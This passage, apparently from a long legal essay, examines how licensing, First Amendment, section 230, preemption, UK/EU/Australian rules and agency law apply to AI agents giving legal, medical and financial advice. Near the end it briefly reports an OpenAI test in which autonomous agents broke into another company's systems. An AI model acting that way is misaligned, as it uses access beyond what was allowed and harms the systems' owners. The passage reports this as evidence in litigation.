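The company can point out that its staff chose the training data and wrote the model's instructions, and that people commonly use software to express themselves. But nobody at the company decided to say any particular sentence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold at an early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

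Relying on the user's right to receive information avoids the problem of authorship, because a tenant facing eviction has an obvious interest in an explanation of his defences, whoever or whatever wrote it. In *Chiles*, Justice Jackson would have limited patients' interest to advice within the standard of care, because they can't evaluate competing medical claims themselves. Her reasoning applies with some force to chatbot users, but the majority did not accept her approach.

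Much of an agent's work consists of actions rather than advice. An order to buy 50 shares uses words, as every contract does, but a state that regulates the order is regulating the purchase. Similarly, a prescription renewal authorises a pharmacist to release a drug. Court papers are harder to classify because they contain arguments. The Second Circuit noted that Upsolve's volunteers would not draft pleadings, file documents or appear in court, and left open whether rules against drafting and appearing regulate speech or conduct. An agent that signs a tenant's name and submits his answer without asking him is representing him, which is harder to call speech than a conversation about his options.

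Credit reports also have some protection, but less than political speech. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a construction company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court let the builder keep its damages award without the proof of fault that the First Amendment requires in cases about public debate. False claims to hold a licence have even less protection when they mislead customers, because fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that governments have always been able to punish. A company could still defend such a claim if it was obviously fictional.

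States can best defend a licensing rule by showing that it restricts who may take responsibility for another person's affairs and leaves everyone free to discuss the subject. That defence is strong against a company whose agent trades or files papers for a user, and fairly strong against one whose agent acts as a user's regular adviser. It is weakest when a state tries to punish a single answer to a personal question. Free speech challenges could therefore force states to narrow some rules and gather evidence of harm, but they are unlikely to end licensing for AI agents.

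### When section 230 protects an AI company

Congress passed section 230 in 1996 to stop courts from holding websites liable for their users' posts. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. The immunity overrides inconsistent state law, including state criminal law, but doesn't affect federal criminal law.

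If a user posts bad legal advice on a forum, the forum's owner is normally immune. A chatbot's advice is different because no other user wrote it. The chatbot's company can argue that the information still came from other people, because the model learned from their writing and responded to a user's prompt. This argument is plausible when an agent copies a paragraph from a web page and identifies the source, but much less plausible when it combines a tenant's facts with what it has learned about housing law to produce a defence that appears nowhere online.

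Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI which generates new content goes beyond the selecting and organising that section 230 protects. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's main authors, have also said they don't think it covers generative AI. These remarks don't bind courts, and no federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

*Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (Fourth Circuit, 2022) is a useful guide because it involved both section 230 and the FCRA. The defendants ran a website that collected court and other public records, summarised them and sold the results. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had made criminal records misleading by leaving out or rewording details, and had ignored several duties of a consumer reporting agency.

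The court let all the claims proceed, for two reasons. First, some of them did not treat the site as a publisher. A claim treats a defendant as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the defendant liable for giving information to third parties, and the liability depends on the content being improper. The duty to show a consumer her own file involves no third party, and the duty to obtain certain promises from employers before selling them a report applies even if the report is accurate. Second, the claims about inaccuracy did treat the site as a publisher, but the site had allegedly contributed to the errors through its own summaries and was therefore partly responsible for the content.

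The second reason applies to an AI agent that summarises public records about a job applicant. If the agent reports a dismissed charge as a conviction, it has introduced an error that wasn't in the court record. The first reason may matter even more for licensing. A ban on unlicensed practice usually applies whether the advice is good or bad, so a state could argue that liability doesn't depend on improper content. The company would respond that personal legal advice is unlawful because of what it contains. Courts outside the Fourth Circuit have also often defined publishing more broadly.

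User-made characters are the hardest case because the user and the company's model both contribute text to the conversation. A user might create a character called "Anna, licensed immigration lawyer" and write her opening message. Section 230 probably protects the site from liability for that description, as it would protect a social network hosting the same words on a profile. But if the company's model then generates advice to another user to skip an immigration hearing, the character's creator did not write that advice. In Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies, the title and the licence number may also have had different authors.

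The division is less clear if Anna's creator has told the model to give a particular false licence number whenever someone asks, because the model is then repeating content that the creator supplied. Courts have often asked whether a website materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit denied immunity for questions that made users state discriminatory preferences, but allowed it for what users wrote in an open comments box. By analogy, a site that merely runs Anna's instructions has a reasonable claim to immunity for the number. That claim is weaker if the site offers "lawyer" as a ready-made role or trains its model to make professional characters more convincing.

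An AI company that uses the First Amendment to defend a chatbot's answers as its own speech may also undermine its defence under section 230, which protects only speech that comes from someone else. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, when it held that the company's recommendations were its own expression and therefore not immune. An AI company can reduce this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information. Even so, section 230 probably covers only what users write, what an agent quotes, and the output of some chatbot characters that closely follow a user's script. It offers little protection when an agent places trades or files court papers, because neither is publishing.

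### How far federal law overrides state licensing

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a national policy on AI. Athni reports that it directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws considered too obstructive. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and the president's advisers to draft a federal statute.

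A president can't cancel a state law by executive order alone, so the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation overrides the state's rule. The interstate commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mainly affected farmers in other states. A state has a good defense against that argument if it licenses advice to its own residents and treats local and outside companies alike.

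Congress could preempt state law directly but does not appear to have done so for AI as of early December 2026. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Even the House version exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems.

Most of this argument depends on whether a state law is general or specific to AI. The executive order is about "State AI laws", a phrase that naturally describes Illinois's therapy act, California's AB 489 and Delaware's ban on nonhuman medical practice. The phrase doesn't naturally describe Illinois's nineteenth-century Attorney Act or Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which apply to anyone who does the work or claims the title. A company could argue that a general law becomes an AI law when a state enforces it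 against a chatbot. But that reading would give software an exemption that a person doing the same work lacks, and nothing in the order clearly requires it.

Federal statutes already preempt some state rules. Since 1996, for example, states have generally been unable to require SEC-registered investment advisers to register with them too, although they can still prosecute those advisers for fraud. A company whose AI agent recommends funds can therefore replace many state registrations with one federal registration. Medical companies have no equivalent option, because under FDA regulations federal device law doesn't preempt state licensing of the practice of medicine. FDA approval of a diagnostic chatbot would therefore leave state licensing requirements in place.

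If Congress authorised AI agents to give legal or medical advice, that would override state licensing laws, including the oldest ones, under the reasoning of *Sperry v. Florida* (1963). Sperry, who wasn't a lawyer, prepared patent applications in Florida, and the Florida Bar tried to stop him on the grounds that he was practising law without a licence. The Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not forbid this work, because a federal statute let the Patent Office authorise nonlawyers to do it and the office had registered him. Until Congress gives AI agents similar authorisation, preemption is mainly a threat to state laws written for AI.

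## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia draw the line

A company whose chatbot tells a tenant which defence to argue may be practising law without a licence in Illinois, but it needs no licence in England. Parliament reserved only a few kinds of legal work there, so anyone can give most legal advice. British, EU and Australian law also define investment advice differently, and the EU's highest court has taken an unusual approach to credit scores.

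### England's short list of reserved work

Section 12 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* reserves six activities in England and Wales: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain legal documents, preparing probate papers (which deal with a dead person's estate), notarial work and administering oaths. It is a crime to do this work without being entitled to. Legal advice is not on the list, as the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* confirms. The main exception is immigration advice, which is restricted by a separate 1999 statute.

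Suppose the tenant with the broken heating lived in Leeds instead of Chicago. His AI agent could tell him which defence to use and write to his landlord without its provider needing authorisation. The provider might need authorisation only if the agent started to run the case or drafted his defence, because the list includes preparing an "instrument relating to court proceedings".

In *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that to "carry on" litigation is to direct and control the work and take responsibility for it. Unqualified staff in a law firm may therefore do the work for a solicitor who supervises them properly. Sometimes the solicitor must approve each step beforehand, but for routine work, regular meetings and sample checks may be enough. The appeal was about unqualified staff and didn't mention AI. If the same reasoning applies to software, a law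 firm could let an AI agent do routine litigation work under a solicitor's supervision.

People who represent themselves have less freedom to delegate: they may conduct their own cases, but they can't hand that over to an unauthorised helper, except for mechanical tasks such as posting a claim form. Uploading a defence the tenant has approved looks like a mechanical task. If the agent decides what to file and when, whether that is allowed depends on whether its provider has assumed responsibility for the litigation, which the court described as a matter of fact and degree. A disclaimer might help the provider more here than under the American conduct rules, since responsibility is part of the test.

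### The first AI law firms

A company can also seek authorisation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The firm is meant to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

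A client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system writes the documents, handles correspondence and guides the client through each stage, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* lists launch prices of £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before a lawsuit, and £50 for the claim form and particulars of claim.

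The system can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. In *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), Young said that a rule-based program controls the language model and a lawyer checks documents the model writes before they go out. He also said that lawyers now change so little in these documents that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

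Garfield's first trial took place at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026. A freelance HR consultant won £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim. The Law Gazette reports that the system prepared the case and a human barrister argued it at a three-hour hearing. The firm says the consultant spent about £400 (Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*). Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) states that no human lawyer was involved in preparing the documents, which conflicts with what Young told Thomas in April.

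The court hasn't published the judgment, so outsiders can't tell how much the quality of the documents mattered. The firm says clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered £500,000 for them. That money is useful to small businesses that might otherwise have written off the debts, but the figures don't show what share of the claims succeeded.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration cases. It applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria and flags questions of judgement for a human, such as whether an applicant is credible. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that by November LawFairy had completed its first consumer case, a UK visa for a Swiss national. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, warned in Thomas's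 article that fixed rules may miss an exception. He also asked whether complaints systems can handle a case in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

Garfield's clients have an insurer, an established complaints process and solicitors who answer for the work. Someone who gets a similar letter from a general chatbot may have none of these. General consumer and data protection law may apply, but it was not written for AI legal advice. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that there are almost no standards written for consumer AI legal tools, and that 58% of the related standards it found are non-binding guidance with no enforcement.

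A narrow list of activities that need a licence makes most AI advice lawful, but the duties that come with a licence don't apply to advice that needs none. In Illinois, a person who takes unlicensed advice may also have no claim for malpractice, but the state can try to stop the company. In England, the licensing rules give no grounds to stop a company whose advice doesn't need a licence.

Parliament could lengthen the list. Richard Orpin, the board's chief executive, thinks the case for reviewing it is growing because AI blurs the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice (Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*). But about 32% of adults with a legal problem in England and Wales get no professional help, and reserving more work for lawyers could take chatbots away from them too. Orpin has also suggested possible minimum standards for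 AI legal tools, which would add some protection without reserving advice for lawyers. In the board's survey of 1,000 adults, people wanted a minimum guarantee of accuracy, consent before any consequential step, some human oversight, a way to seek redress, and protection of their safety and data.

### Three definitions of investment advice

The UK regulates investment advice more tightly than legal advice. Under article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order 2001, a company needs authorisation if, by way of business, it advises an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Advice about a type of investment, such as index funds in general, is not covered. Since 2018, most firms that are already authorised have faced a narrower test, which covers only personal recommendations, so an unauthorised AI company can face a wider definition of advice than a bank does.

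The EU uses the narrower test for everyone. Under the MiFID II directive, investment advice means a "personal recommendation" about a particular financial instrument. The firm must either present the recommendation as suitable for the person or base it on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public doesn't count. A similar distinction between personal and impersonal advice protected Lowe's newsletters in the United States, but the EU makes it part of the definition of advice.

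Australia's definition is the widest of the three. Under section 766B of the Corporations Act 2001, financial product advice is any recommendation or opinion that is intended to influence a decision about a financial product or a class of products, or that someone could reasonably regard as having that intention. A business usually needs a licence to give such advice, even if the advice is general. Advice becomes personal, and carries stricter duties, if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so.

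In 2021 Australia's High Court applied this test to Westpac, a bank whose staff had phoned customers and encouraged them to move their pension savings into Westpac accounts. The bank had told customers that its advice was general, but the court held that it was personal because a reasonable customer might expect the bank to have considered their objectives. A chatbot that asks about someone's debts and then recommends a fund would create much the same expectation, regardless of its terms of service.

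The table shows how the definitions would probably apply if an unlicensed company's chatbot gave each answer as part of a business.

| The chatbot's answer | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Index funds hold all the shares in an index." | Not advice | Not advice | Not advice |
| "Index funds are a better choice than gold." | Not regulated advice | Not advice | General advice |
| "Fund X is a good buy", with no reference to the user | Regulated advice | Probably not advice | General advice |
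| "With your savings and age, buy Fund X." | Regulated advice | Advice | Personal advice |

None of these definitions requires a separate fee for the advice, though a company that earns nothing from its chatbot could argue that it isn't running an advice business. If an agent also chooses and buys the fund without asking the user, the UK and the EU treat that as managing investments, which is a separate activity.

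The UK has also created a category between general guidance and full advice, called targeted support. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advice, confirmed the rules in February 2026 (FCA, *PS25/22*), and the regime began on 6 April. Authorised firms may now give one-off "ready-made suggestions" to groups of customers who share a need (CMS, *Targeted support*). For example, a pension company might identify customers in their fifties who are saving too little and suggest that they all raise their contributions.

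An authorised firm could use an AI agent to sort customers into these groups. But an agent that reads one customer's accounts and picks a fund for them gives more personal help than the regime allows, and an AI company without FCA permission can't use the regime. Early interest was limited, with only 19 firms using the FCA's pre-application service in January, according to Panayi (2026), in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live*.

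### What financial regulators have said about chatbots

The FCA has publicly stated that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. Gareth Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. Article 53 gives the challenge some support, since it contains no exemption for general tools and a chatbot can easily discuss the merits of a particular share. The FCA's view affects whom it pursues, but a court could read the order differently.

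*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), carried out by Sheldon Mills for the FCA's board, found that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few realised that formal routes to compensation wouldn't apply. Only 9% use traditional advice. Mills warned that regulating by activity could let general-purpose tools shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight.

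Mills nevertheless considered the activity-based approach broadly sound. He urged the FCA to study the effect of general-purpose models within three to six months, rather than recommending an immediate extension, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). In October the FCA was incorporating six of his seven recommendations into existing work and urging AI providers to clarify the limits of chatbot guidance (EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026)).

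The FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out advocating legislative change in an interview for Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Three days earlier, Professional Adviser had reported an FCA board member's view that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring. If so, users will still lack protection even if clearer warnings from chatbots help them understand that.

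The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA told regulated firms that the business and its senior managers keep their obligations when they use an agent. This leaves largely open what obligations apply to an AI company without FCA authorisation whose customers connect its agent to their own accounts.

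The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, takes a similar position. In a May 2024 statement, it told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, including when staff use public chatbots without approval. In March 2025 it warned consumers that public AI tools may be neither authorised to give investment advice nor obliged to act in their best interests, but it did not specify when a chatbot's developer would need a licence.

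The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has long applied its licensing rules to automated advice, and it expects licensed firms to have people who understand the algorithms they use. In January 2026 ASIC named AI as an area where companies operate at the edge of regulation, and said it was up to the government to decide whether to regulate new services. ASIC doesn't appear to have published a view on whether a general chatbot needs a licence, although Australia's wide definition of advice makes the question more pressing there than in the EU.

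### When a credit score is itself the decision

The EU's approach to credit scores starts with how the score affects the person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that the person consents to, that a contract requires, or that the law authorises.

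In 2018 a person identified as OQ, who had been refused a loan, asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated OQ's score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. If that was right, OQ faced a problem, because the lender usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

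The EU Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies avoid the law by having one calculate the score and another formally refuse the loan.

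The American court in *Zabriskie* looked at what Fannie Mae intended rather than how lenders used its answer, which would have been central under the SCHUFA judgment. A test based on reliance can therefore apply to a supplier even if it describes its product as a tool, a preliminary step or an opinion.

The same reasoning could apply to software that scores job applicants. If an employer interviews everyone who scores 4 or more and never looks at the other applications, the score in practice determines who is rejected. The supplier couldn't defend itself simply by pointing out that the employer sent the rejection emails. But it might still show that it only processed data on the employer's instructions, in which case the GDPR places most of the responsibility on the employer.

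The test has a practical weakness, because a supplier's legal position depends on what its customers do. A bank that seriously considers an applicant's income and explanation may not be drawing strongly on the score, while another bank may use the same score to reject everyone below 600. The supplier might not know how each bank uses the score. It could ask customers to promise a human review, but that wouldn't help if the reviewer always followed the score.

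In February 2025 the court clarified the resulting rights in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If an agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. These rulings don't bind British courts, because both came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

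### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and tell applicants about it.

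These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so people can already use the rights that the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments recognised.

Unlike the SCHUFA test, the Act's classification depends on what a system is intended to do. The developer of a general chatbot can say it didn't intend its product to score borrowers. But if a lender turns that chatbot into a credit-scoring system, the Act can treat the lender as the system's provider, with the duties that would otherwise fall on the company that put it on the market.

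## Which person the law treats as the professional

American licensing laws forbid any "person" to do certain work without a licence. The word usually covers human beings and companies, but not software. An AI agent can therefore do everything such a law describes without itself breaking it, so a regulator has to decide which person or company to treat as having done the work.

### Software as an instrument

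Under a comment in the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an "instrumentality" of the people who use it, and if it malfunctions unexpectedly, they face the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook chapter on agency law, gives the same rule, even for a machine that acts as a go-between.

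The Restatement isn't legislation, but courts often rely on it. If they follow it here, a company can't blame its AI agent as it might blame an employee who disobeyed orders. Responsibility for the regulated work has to fall on the developer, the deployer, a professional who supervises the agent, or the user.

The comment is little help in choosing among them, because it assigns a program to whoever "uses" it. In 2006 that was typically a business that ran a program to deal with its customers. When a tenant asks ChatGPT about his eviction, OpenAI uses the program to provide a service, and the tenant uses it to get help. Read literally, the comment could make the tenant responsible for the legal advice he receives.

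Agency law also assumes one principal and one agent. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it has no single person to be loyal to. Lee, in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, reaches a similar conclusion from how companies build these systems. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as discretion and loyalty, but doubts that the usual remedies of monitoring and incentives will work on software this fast and hard to interpret.

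O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents because current models can read and reason about laws. That might make the agents behave better, but a client who loses her home because of bad advice would still need a defendant able to pay damages.

Making AI agents legal persons would not solve this problem either. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. If an AI agent with legal personhood held a licence and had no human officeholder, the licensing board would have no one to summon. Several US states already let an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, according to *The Phantom Agent*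 (Gervais and Nay, 2026).

### The developer and the deployer

A developer is the regulated actor if supplying the model amounts to supplying the professional service. The makers of the currency-trading program in *Vartuli* were regulated actors because their product did one regulated job. The case against a developer is stronger if it advertises its model for tax or medical work, trains it specially for that work, or takes a share of what each client pays. The case is stronger still if the model runs on the developer's own computers and the developer's logs show that customers rely on the model for regulated advice.

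The developer's best reply is that it sells a general component, which another company chose to turn into an adviser. The maker of a word processor doesn't practise law when a law firm uses its software. This reply works well if the deployer writes the agent's instructions and the developer earns the same whatever the model does. It doesn't work for a product like ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers it to the public itself, with no other company as the deployer.

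The deployer is usually the most natural candidate for the professional, because it chooses the task, puts its name on the service and collects the fee. In the *Reynoso* bankruptcy case and the LegalZoom case, judges attributed the legal work to the company that offered it to customers, even though software had done much of it. The argument for treating the deployer as the professional is strongest when it has connected the agent to a court's filing system or a brokerage account and decides what the agent may do without asking. Coinbase accepted this role when it registered a company, rather than the software, as the investment adviser behind its AI agent.

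Under the Restatement's comment, a company that uses a model to serve its clients can't defend itself by saying that the model did something nobody told it to do. A deployer could make a better argument that it is only a vendor, because the customer configures the software and makes the decisions. Workday, which sells hiring software, has been making this argument in court since 2023.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

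Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Federal anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California held that Workday could plausibly be such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between delegating this function to software and to people. If the statutes did make that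 distinction, an employer could avoid them by replacing an outside recruiter with a program that sorted applicants in the same way.

She tested the point with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly programs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers buy it without knowing this. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor is liable as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

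Most software companies would still fall outside the ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet nor the company whose email service delivers the rejections is the employer's agent, because their software plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

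The agent in this ruling is a company, so the ruling is consistent with the Restatement, under which software can't be an agent. But the ruling is of limited use in licensing cases. Lin was interpreting statutes that expressly mention agents, and many licensing laws don't. She also had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and as a trial judge she can't bind other courts.

The same order shows how a functional trigger can fail. Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency, which the statutes define as someone who regularly "procures" employees. Lin rejected this argument because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and screening applicants is different from finding them. Workday could thus do much of a recruiter's work without meeting that definition.

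The case grew on 16 May 2025, when Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim together. The standard at that stage is low, and courts look harder once both sides have exchanged evidence, according to the law firm DWT (2025). On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring age claims based on a policy's effects, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June she mostly refused to dismiss the latest claims, including one that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Workday failed to get permission for an early appeal of the age ruling.

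On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored them. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

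How an employer configured Workday's tool affects whether Workday was its agent, as well as the size of the group. If the employer set every criterion and the tool merely applied them, the tool would be closer to Lin's spreadsheet. If the employer only switched on a feature that Workday had designed and trained, it handed over much more of the judgement. Employers may have configured the tool differently, so Workday could turn out to be the agent of some and an ordinary supplier to others.

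Holding a vendor responsible doesn't release the customer. California's hiring rules let regulators treat vendors as agents but leave employers responsible for discriminatory results, according to Holland & Hart. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### The supervising professional and the user

A licensed professional may be the regulated actor if she directs the AI agent's work and takes responsibility for it. A radiologist who uses software to find tumours is still practising medicine. The American Bar Association's model rules make lawyers responsible for the nonlawyers who help them. In 2012 the association changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of the relevant rule, which makes the rule easier to apply to software. Garfield.Law's named solicitors have a similar role in England.

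The theory depends on real supervision. It is convincing if the client hired the professional and the professional chose the system, sees the client's facts and can reject the output. The theory is weaker when a doctor approves 600 AI-written prescriptions in a six-hour shift, which leaves her 36 seconds for each, including the time to open the file.

If a patient is then harmed, the doctor's best reply is that she couldn't have found the error. That may be true, but it undermines the arrangement, because it suggests that no licensed person exercised any judgement, which would make the company behind the software look like the practitioner. A lawyer in the same position has a further problem, because the model rules also forbid lawyers to help others practise without a licence. Utah seems to have recognised the risk for doctors. In its prescription trial, it promised not to enforce the licensing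 law against clinicians who are only the named prescriber, which suggests that the law doesn't clearly allow that role.

The remaining candidate is the user. If the agent is a tool she uses to handle her own affairs, nobody is acting for another person, and there may be no regulated professional. This account fits best when she gives specific instructions and approves the result, especially if she runs a downloaded open model on her own computer, because then no company is providing her with a service.

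Many users turn to an AI agent because they can't do the work themselves. Licensing exists to protect people in that position, so it would be odd to treat them as the professional whenever the adviser is software. But a user becomes the professional when she does the work for others. If a retired secretary charges her neighbours $100 each for wills that ChatGPT writes, she is probably practising law without a licence, whatever a court decides about OpenAI.

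### Whether a company can intend what its model does

For some claims, a plaintiff must identify the right company and also show its state of mind. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. His disparate impact claims survived. These concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, and they require no proof of intent.

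The same issue divides OpenAI and Nippon Life, the insurer suing over ChatGPT's legal help to Graciela Dela Torre. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT only predicts suitable words, so it can't have the knowledge or intent needed to induce a breach of contract or assist an abuse of court procedure. Kalish reports that Nippon Life replies that the intent was OpenAI's, as shown by how OpenAI trained the model. Nippon Life also cites *The Phantom Agent* for evidence that AI agents behave in ways that courts usually take as signs of intent. OpenAI answers that intent depends on whether the AI "desired" the outcome, and that persistence is not enough to show this.

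Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never needed to look inside anyone's mind. Courts infer intent from behaviour, hold people to contracts that they signed as a joke, and convict companies, which have no minds. On this view, intent is a legal device for assigning responsibility. The article proposes five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
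- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where the company has deployed it, with a lower threshold in fields such as finance and health care

The authors support the second factor with an experiment in which agents faced a series of failures. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its assigned goal, even when it stopped trying to complete the task. The authors would treat an agent's conduct as evidence about the developers, deployers and users behind it, and don't propose to blame the software itself. Nay has a commercial interest in the subject as the head of Norm Ai, which Nay (2026) describes as building legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents.

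The article helps Nippon Life less than the insurer suggests. An agent that sticks to its task shows that it is pursuing a goal, but the goal of reopening the case was Dela Torre's. To win on the contract claim, Nippon Life also has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement. ChatGPT allegedly read a letter from Dela Torre's lawyer saying that the case could not be reopened. If an OpenAI employee had read the letter at work, the law would usually treat the company as knowing its contents. But that rule covers legal agents, and under the Restatement a program isn't one. Nippon Life therefore has to prove that OpenAI's monitoring made people at the company aware of the chats, or persuade the court to extend the rule to software.

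Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's report on agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. The report called the agents "hyperfocused", which weakens the argument that OpenAI's models merely predict words. But those agents were working autonomously on a security test, so the report is poor evidence of what ChatGPT did for one user in 2025.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid the dispute. They accept that AI programs lack human intentions and propose that courts use objective standards instead. Where a law requires intent, a court could presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it acted reasonably. In their view, replacing a human agent with software should not lower anyone's duty of care. A company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's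 work would owe clients the highest standard of care.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes requires intent mainly to protect people's freedom, for instance by sparing speakers who make honest mistakes about public figures. They think software has no such freedom to protect. One objection is that the company behind the software has legitimate interests, and that a legislature may have required intent deliberately. In *Zabriskie*, the requirement that a company intend to supply consumer reports kept an ordinary loan-buying program outside the FCRA. If foreseeable use were enough, almost any database company could become a reporting agency.

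Many of the claims in this field don't depend on the dispute at all:

| What the plaintiff or regulator must establish | Does it require intent or knowledge? |
|---|---|
| A company practised law or medicine without a licence | Usually not |
| A company acted as an unregistered investment adviser | No |
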